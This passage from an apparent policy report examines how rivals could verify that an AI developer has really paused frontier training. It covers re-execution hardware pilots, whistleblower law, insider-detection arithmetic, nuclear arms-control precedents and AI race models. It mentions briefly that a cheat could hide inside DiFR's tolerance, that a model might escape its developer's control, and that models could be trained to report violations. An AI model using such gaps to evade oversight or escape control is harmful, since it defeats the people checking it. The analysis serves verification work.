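Other groups are testing re-execution on working hardware. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026 alongside a major computer security conference. Roy Rinberg, then at Harvard and later one of FlashProve's creators, presented a prototype that reproduces a model's answers despite the rounding problem. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion of how to record a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, since a verifier can only sample what has been recorded. In their summary, the organisers described many of the approaches as "not yet ready to deploy at scale".

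Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that comes closer to Cankaya's full design. It combines network taps with DiFR, a re-execution method, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. DiFR tests whether an answer is statistically consistent with the declared model, without requiring every digit to match. This makes it easier to use with ordinary software, but leaves a small tolerance in which a cheat could hide something. Amodo is working separately on fingerprinting network data, designing taps, analysing power use and wiping memory.

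Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site for verification tools on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the tools, controls the test plan, and publishes its results, including failures. This should make a good result more convincing than one from a developer's own test.

The two companies describe these projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which gives no measurements from either. Both projects are very small compared with a frontier developer's fleet. If a rack holds 64 chips, a fleet of a million chips would fill more than 15,000 racks, and a verifier would have to install taps throughout, keep them working and investigate the mismatches. Neither project has demonstrated this at even one large data centre.

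## Whistleblowers and the laws that protect them

Taps, meters and registers work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Employees can report a secret training run wherever it takes place, including on a partner's chips or in an unlisted building. They can also describe intentions, which instruments can't measure. A researcher may know whether a supposedly minor experiment is a step towards the next model, or whether Anthropic had ever planned to start pretraining in November.

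Most insiders know only part of what a developer is doing. An engineer might see colleagues preparing new training data without knowing where the run will take place, and an accountant might see the bill for the chips without knowing what they were used for. Either could still tell a verifier where to look.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could verify a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a few loyal insiders who lie well could keep a secret.

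### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for later reinforcement learning. The reference run is five times that size, so a company that secretly started it would be covered even if it had never trained a large model before.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected for reporting a violation of the law. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An engineer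 who discovered a secret pretraining run would struggle to show that it posed such a danger, because the model would not be finished.

SB 53 does not prohibit training during a voluntary pause, but it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a way to reach a higher standard of security and alignment. If the company were secretly training, his statement would arguably break this rule, and the law would protect an employee who reasonably believed that it did and reported it to the authorities. A court might still decide that a training schedule is not part of managing catastrophic risk. The argument would be weaker for a company that had given a commercial reason for its pause.

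A developer could remove much of this doubt by writing its pause into its framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework and comply with it, so breaking the pause would be illegal and any employee could report it. The company could still change the framework, and would have up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. Those 30 days would cover most of a six-week delay, so the company would also need to promise advance notice of any change.

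This protection covers employees only if they report to the state's Attorney General, another government authority or someone inside the company with the relevant responsibility. It does not cover telling a journalist or a competitor, so a rival would learn of a secret run only if officials made it public. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

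Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employees who do so get monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries. These summaries could alert a board to a training run that executives had hidden from it, though they might arrive after a six-week delay had ended.

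The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, so METR's staff at Anthropic could not rely on it. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, although the employee can also sue for damages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that could override parts of the law.

### Federal law

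Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

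Breaking a voluntary promise does not in itself violate federal law, so to be protected, an employee would usually have to show that the secret run was dangerous. If Anthropic had announced that it needed certain safeguards and then went ahead without them, an employee could argue that the company had recognised a danger and failed to respond. A general fear of powerful AI would probably not be specific enough.

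The bill is not yet law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The defence bill was still pending in early December.

For now, securities law probably gives Anthropic's employees their best protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, and a false claim about a training delay could qualify. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people whose information leads to large SEC penalties can also receive 10% to 30% of the money, and the reward programme has paid out more than $2 billion, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). At those rates, an informant would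 receive $4 million to $12 million from penalties like the $40 million that Musk and Tesla paid in total.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off listing its shares. Its staff therefore have less of this protection, but they could still take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Training during a voluntary pause does not breach the Act, but developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The reference run is 50 times larger than that. If a developer planned to sell the model in Europe and hid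 the run from the Commission, an employee could probably report the missing notification. A developer that notified the Commission in confidence while telling rivals it had stopped would not break this rule.

The Directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. That could help a rival learn of a secret training run. However, European law would do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco fired by an American employer, so anonymity would matter more than the Directive's protection to staff at most frontier developers.

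### What a laboratory could add alone

A developer could waive its confidentiality terms so that any current or former worker could tell anyone, including journalists, rivals and evaluators, whether a pretraining run above a stated size had begun before a stated date. This would go further than a section of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, which already bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities. The waiver would reveal almost nothing about the model because it would cover only that question.

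Workers would also need to know that they would keep their shares if they spoke out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's staff may face a similar conflict, since exposing a secret training run could reduce the value of their shares.

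A reward could offset that loss. Suppose a developer gave an independent trustee $50 million to pay the first person who proved its claim false. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the cost of renting chips for the reference run, and an honest developer would get the money back.

The developer could also fund an outside hotline in advance, on terms that prevented it from closing the hotline during the pause. The hotline could provide lawyers and pass details of reports to an embedded evaluator. Some reports would be mistaken. If each of 3,000 employees had a 0.1% chance a year of wrongly reporting permitted research as a secret run, the hotline would receive about three false reports a year. The evaluator could check most of these against scheduler logs, but a report about an undeclared site would require a search elsewhere.

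Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is active or planned. This would take little effort, but he thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. It would work better if an evaluator chose the signatories at random, because the company could not then rely on five people it trusted.

### What insiders have disclosed

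On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had worked on model training there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

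Coxon's resignation shows that someone who knows about training may give up a job to warn the public, and that colleagues may support the warning without leaving. But he gave his opinion of where the companies were heading. Someone who exposed a secret training run would be disclosing a confidential fact, and would face a much greater risk of being sued.

In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to train new models at all. These disclosures suggest that a secret training run might leak, though the article identifies no particular run that a rival could check.

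The article also cites an Anthropic spokesperson who, six days before Amodei's essay, mentioned delays to pretraining "for a recent model" to allow for more security. If this was the delay in Amodei's essay, Anthropic had not invented it for the essay. However, the spokesperson may have meant an earlier model, and the information still came from the company.

### How many insiders are enough

Suppose N people know about a secret run and each has a probability p of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

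1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.5%, the chance of detection within a year is 78% with 300 insiders and 14% with 30. The 0.5% is only an assumption. Because a year is long compared with a training run, the table also gives the chances for shorter periods, assuming insiders are equally likely to report at any time.

| People who know | Within a year | Within 90 days | Within six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
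| 300 | 78% | 31% | 16% |
| 30 | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |

A few weeks without a report should therefore do little to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the developer is cheating, and that 300 people would know if it were. After six weeks without a report, its estimate should fall only to 17%. After a year without one, it should fall to 5%, assuming that any cheating would have continued all year.

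Better protection and rewards would help by raising p, each insider's chance of reporting per year. For a 95% chance of detection within 90 days with 300 insiders, p would need to be about 4%, eight times the assumed figure. Later reports would still have some value, because the prospect of exposure after the run might deter a company from starting it.

### Biopreparat and the independence assumption

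The Soviet germ weapons programme shows how badly this model can fail. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but soon expanded its secret germ weapons work. It did much of this work through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that it had employed more than 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions but little firm evidence until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

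Suppose only 1,000 of those employees knew what the work was for. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, the model predicts about 75 reports over 15 years and a less than 1% chance of no reports in the first year. A single defection in those 15 years implies an annual chance of about 0.007% per person, 75 times lower than assumed.

The same reasons kept almost everyone silent. The security police watched the staff, few of whom could travel abroad, and defectors' families would have suffered. Managers told many employees cover stories, and some who knew the truth believed that the United States had a similar programme. Another thousand people under the same conditions would have made exposure only slightly more likely.

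A rival may not know whether a developer's insiders would report secret training. Suppose it considers two cases equally likely, one in which each insider has a 1% chance of reporting in any year and one in which nobody will ever report. The average chance per insider is 0.5%, but 300 insiders give only a 48% chance of detection in a year. Adding more insiders could not raise that above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will ever report.

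AI companies are much more open than Biopreparat was. Their employees can resign, join a competitor or talk to reporters, as Coxon and Mills's sources show. But they may also share reasons to stay quiet, such as valuable stock or a belief that a rival is already cheating. Managers could also choose the most loyal people for a secret run. A classified government project would be closer to the Soviet case.

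Pasechnik's defection also shows how long it can take to act on a report. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders in private. Their inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied doing any weapons work. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

### Interviews and search warrants

A verifier can encourage insiders to come forward. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research under an international agreement. Of the eight that address covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants. He proposes offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, money and asylum that also covers their families, which might have mattered at Biopreparat.

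An insider who is interviewed has to lie to keep the secret, which many people find harder than staying silent. Suppose 300 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a secret run and an evaluator interviews 30 employees at random. The chance that at least one of them knows is 96%. If each insider has a 20% chance of revealing the secret when asked, the interviews have a 45% chance of exposing it. With 100 interviews, the chance rises to 87%. These figures assume that employees' answers are independent, which would not be true if managers coached everyone to give the same answer.

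Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent abuse. He also considers lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, so a result could at most prompt further investigation.

With search warrants, inspectors could find evidence that nobody volunteers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, and inspectors could search offices and computers for those records. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection of any facility in its territory, but no member has ever requested one.

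Both methods would need a law or treaty to work against an unwilling company, but a developer acting alone could still agree to random interviews. It could also let an evaluator search its research records for one purpose, such as finding plans for a training run during the pause, without giving rivals access to the files.

### When fewer people need to know

Staff are especially important for detecting secret research, because much of it needs little hardware. Scher cites an earlier estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But a secret project also needs people who can do frontier research, and he estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of them worldwide.

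Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need only compute. If automation reduced the number of people who knew about a secret run from 300 to 30, the chance of a report within 90 days would fall from 31% to 4%. A run on 161,000 chips would still need people to install and repair the hardware. Some of them might notice a large undeclared site, though they would be less likely than researchers to know what the chips were doing.

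AI systems could also provide evidence. Scher proposes automatically checking the code they write and the questions and answers that pass through monitored chips. He notes that watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching employees. Neither check would cover secret data centres, which he considers the hardest problem.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A developer could also train a model to report violations, but copies of the model would be less independent than human employees because they would share the same weights and tend to make the same choice. They would also have been trained by the developer suspected of cheating.

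## Three states that acted alone: the Soviet test halt, South Africa and Iraq

A developer that stops training unilaterally hopes that its rivals will believe it and perhaps stop too. Governments have also halted weapons tests or destroyed weapons unilaterally. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985, South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had dismantled its bombs, and Iraq destroyed much of its banned arsenal in 1991. The three differed widely in how well they convinced other governments.

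### The Soviet test halt

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He first promised a halt until the end of the year, then extended it four times. By August 1986 the United States had carried out 15 tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost 19 months.

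Before the halt began, a State Department official wrote that the United States doubted anyone could verify a complete ban, and that it needed tests to keep its deterrent credible (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*). A year into the halt, the department said a moratorium was "not in our security interests". Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev had announced the latest extension mainly to encourage President Reagan's critics in the West.

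The halt may not have set the Soviet military back much. The Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987 and the United States 62, as van der Vink and Paine noted in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). A state can stop for 19 months and still keep up with its rival by testing more often before and after. Anthropic's critics raised a similar objection, suggesting that its delay was an ordinary gap between training runs.

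Gorbachev also let Americans monitor a test site. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismometers around each country's main test site. A joint team opened the first station, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The same day, the Communist Party leadership approved the project and ordered press and television coverage, as the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) records. By the end of August three stations were operating about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

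An underground explosion sends vibrations through the rock, and high-frequency recordings help seismologists distinguish it from an earthquake. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that permanent instruments in deep boreholes would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of TNT, thousands of times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb.

But the stations opened 11 months into the halt, and the teams were still installing the borehole instruments when it ended. The three stations also surrounded only one test site. On 1 August 1986 a tremor occurred near another, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Recordings from the region did not reveal the cause, and only data from more distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith in *Geosciences*. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who proposed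 the project, cited an estimate that verifying a one-kiloton limit would take 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union (Cochran, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). An evaluator in one declared data centre would have similarly limited coverage.

Both governments also restricted the scientists. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, it shut the stations down around each test so the Americans could not use them to measure its weapons. Between the end of the halt and April 1987, the stations were off about half the time. The Reagan administration limited Soviet seismologists to seven-day visits unless they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring explosions.

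The stations did influence Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, but Congress dropped the measure that autumn. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) credit Soviet openness with a "dramatic impact" on the House, but all three took part in these efforts and may overrate their effect.

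Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to a ban was the wish of several American administrations to keep testing new weapons, not verification. Paine had also campaigned for a ban, but the technical record supports much of the argument. Throughout the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a 150-kiloton limit on tests. Their estimates of the explosions' size were too high because the officials did not fully correct for the rock beneath the Soviet site, which carries vibrations better than the rock in Nevada.

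Officials also emphasised that a seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would have reduced the error to a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)). In 1988 Washington's preferred on-site method measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismometers measured 140. The State Department declared that the United States had complied with the limit.

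Two other Soviet halts were more successful. President Eisenhower joined one in 1958 after five months. Gorbachev announced another in October 1991, and France joined the following April. In October 1992 President Bush signed a law that suspended American tests and required negotiations on a complete ban. The negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It has never entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. By 1992 seismologists had better data, but the Cold War had also ended. The stations had helped show that a ban could be verified, and this evidence mattered more once the American government was willing to accept a ban.

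### South Africa's production records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them in secret. In 1991 it accepted IAEA inspections and declared its nuclear material, but it did not admit to the bombs until President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993. According to South African History Online, the government had hoped never to admit the programme had existed, but growing international scrutiny made that impossible.

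South Africa said it had destroyed the bombs' components, drawings and software, so inspectors concentrated on the uranium. If South Africa had produced more weapons-grade uranium than it declared, it might still have enough for a bomb. Checking that its declaration was complete was like checking that an AI developer has declared all its chips.

Inspectors would normally compare what went into the enrichment plant with what came out. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb. The plant separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste, called tails. If F is the weight of uranium fed in and t is the percentage of uranium-235 in the tails, the weight of 90% enriched uranium produced is

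P = F × (0.711 − t) / (90 − t)

A plant that processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium would have produced about 458 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if the tails contained 0.3% uranium-235, but only 347 kilograms if they contained 0.4%. The difference includes about 100 kilograms of uranium-235, four times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. South Africa's operators had thought the tails worthless and hauled them away, so inspectors could not use them to estimate production, according to *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

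However, the plant's operators had kept detailed operating records for 15 years, and inspectors used them to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made. The IAEA reported in September 1992 that its team had visited every site it asked to see, but that the first records South Africa offered were insufficient.

A government could forge old records, so inspectors also checked their age. South Africa kept the records in the country but let inspectors take samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries tested the paper and ink, and all arrived at the same dates, according to another PNNL interview. The operators had broken their own rules by keeping the records so long. If they had followed the rules, inspectors could not have judged whether the declaration was complete.

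The IAEA examined South Africa's former weapons programme between April and August 1993 and reported that September. Heinonen's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) notes that the agency kept checking the production of low-enriched uranium after that. South Africa had convinced the inspectors on the main question within six months of admitting it had built bombs, but they had already been studying its uranium production for more than a year.

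### Iraq's missing proof

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. In April 1991 Iraq declared some of them and hid others. That June, inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had concealed. Iraq then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and did not tell the inspectors until March 1992. It said it had kept no records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it.

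Inspectors tried to work out how many weapons Iraq had left by subtracting those it had used or destroyed from those it had made or bought. They could not complete the calculation without reliable records of the secret destruction. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation, recounts that inspectors could not account for 550 shells and bombs filled with mustard agent and about 16,000 unfilled munitions, mainly because of the secret destruction. Iraq had also moved pieces of destroyed weapons between sites, which made even the true parts of its account harder to believe.

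A UN panel concluded in 1999 that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes, according to the Arms Control Association. But UN inspectors later listed unresolved questions in 29 groups and suggested how Iraq could answer each. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly because they believed that Iraq still had banned weapons. American-led investigators then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

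Better records would have helped, but inspectors also had good reason to distrust Iraq. According to a 1999 United Nations report, Iraq admitted that it had limited its disclosures in 1991 to keep banned weapons. Iraq also had little reason to think that full compliance would satisfy the United States. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations.

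### What made the difference

| | Soviet test halt | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept before anyone asked | Few that outsiders could use | 15 years of plant records | None of the secret destruction |
| Access on the rival's terms | Three stations at one test site, which officials switched off around later tests | Every site that inspectors asked to see | Broad legal rights, but no access to the secret destruction |
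| An observer the rival trusted | American scientists, whose project the White House obstructed | The IAEA, with help from several countries | UN inspectors, whom Iraq deceived |
| A rival that wanted to be persuaded | No in the White House, more so in Congress | Largely yes | Doubtful in Washington |

Three cases are too few to show which of the four matters most, especially as South Africa did well on all of them and Iraq did badly on nearly all. The Soviet case is more informative because the American government's willingness changed between 1985, when it rejected a halt, and 1992, when it accepted one. A government still needs evidence once it is willing to agree, though an unwilling one can always find another doubt.

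A state's openness about one activity is weak evidence that it is not hiding another. While American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union was secretly developing germ weapons through Biopreparat.

### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain costly signals, which a cheater would not find worth imitating. If a degree is easier for capable workers to earn, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful for the job.

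Let B be the benefit of being believed. An act separates honest parties from cheaters if

cost to an honest party < B < cost to a cheater

How much harder a step is for a cheater than for an honest state matters more than how hard it is for either. Iraq gave up real weapons, but because nobody watched, a government that had kept its weapons could have made the same claim without giving up anything. Opening the plant records was fairly easy for an honest South Africa, whereas a cheater would have had to forge 15 years of consistent entries on paper and in ink of the right age.

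Most signals are imperfect, so a rival should ask how much more likely an honest party is to send one than a cheater. Suppose the rival starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be honest or cheating. If 80% of honest developers and 40% of cheaters would announce a pause, an announcement should raise the rival's confidence that the developer is honest from 50% to only 67%. If 80% of honest developers but only 5% of cheaters would open their job logs to an evaluator, opening them should raise that confidence from 50% to 94%.

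### When information makes a race more dangerous

Evidence of restraint may also reveal how far a developer has got, which can encourage its rivals to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

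Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each other team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up gains nothing by catching up as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is above 1. Safety is therefore very low in a close race with high enmity. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

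The table applies their formulas to two teams. A larger μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

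Ignorance is safest in every row. For teams that already know their own capability, learning about rivals usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when enmity and μ are both low, as in the fourth row. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

This is a reason for developers to be careful about which evidence they publish. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published can show rivals how close the race is. An evaluator's statement that no large pretraining job ran between two dates reveals much less. But the model is a poor guide to whether verification works, because each team in it chooses its safety level once and cannot respond if a rival slows down.

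### Later models

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 50. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut back on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the drop in competition outweighs the cuts to safety unless m is high, so sharing information about capabilities usually reduces the risk.

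However, people do not always give up when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Falling behind led players to take more risks. A short game is only a rough guide to how companies behave, but a developer that proves it is far ahead might lead its rivals to take more risks too.

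Two more recent models let firms respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a predictable point. If detection is too slow, they may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, faster detection can also do harm, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. This problem goes away once detection is fast enough.

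In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at speed g, a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. A firm that secretly races while its rival develops AI only as fast as safety research advances gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time before the rival finds out. If g is one half, a firm that went undetected for 90 days, the length of the reference run, would gain a lead of 45 days of full-speed progress. Detection after 14 days would reduce the lead to seven days. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the time before detection.

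Their results also help explain why evidence alone may not be enough. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome, however well the firms can observe each other. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so trust and monitoring can decide which the firms choose. The models cover only two firms and assume both know the risk, but real developers disagree about it.

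### How laboratories differ from states

Some AI developers appear more willing to be persuaded than the Reagan administration was. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed. These answers didn't commit either man to anything, but they suggest that better evidence might change what at least some companies do.

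A developer has less time than these states had. The IAEA spent about two years on South Africa, from its first inspections to its report on the weapons programme. Even the seismologists, who worked unusually fast, took six weeks to set up their first station after signing an agreement, which is as long as Anthropic's minimum delay. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build". A verifier of a short training pause would need to have access, and know how to use it, before the pause begins.

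Training also leaves fewer physical traces than a nuclear test or an enrichment plant. A test shakes the ground, and a plant leaves equipment and waste that inspectors can examine years later. A training run uses a lot of electricity while it lasts, but afterwards the main evidence is files that the developer can copy or delete. If a developer abandoned a secret run and deleted the model and the logs, it would struggle, as Iraq did, to prove what it had destroyed. Even an evaluator who watched the deletion could not be sure no copy remained. The developer should therefore keep its job logs, including those for runs it cancels.

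A developer has an advantage over South Africa here, because the developer's computers create detailed logs automatically. If it published a cryptographic fingerprint of these logs every day, starting well before any pause, an evaluator could rule out later changes without testing paper and ink. The evaluator would still have to check that the logs were accurate and complete when they were created.

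The developer also has more to lose than South Africa did by opening its records. South Africa had given up its weapons and no longer needed to protect its production methods from a competitor. A developer that pauses for six weeks intends to resume, and its logs could show rivals how it trains its models. The Soviet Union faced a similar conflict between openness and secrecy when it resumed testing, and it switched off the seismometers. A developer could instead keep an evaluator in place after the pause, on terms that protect its secrets.
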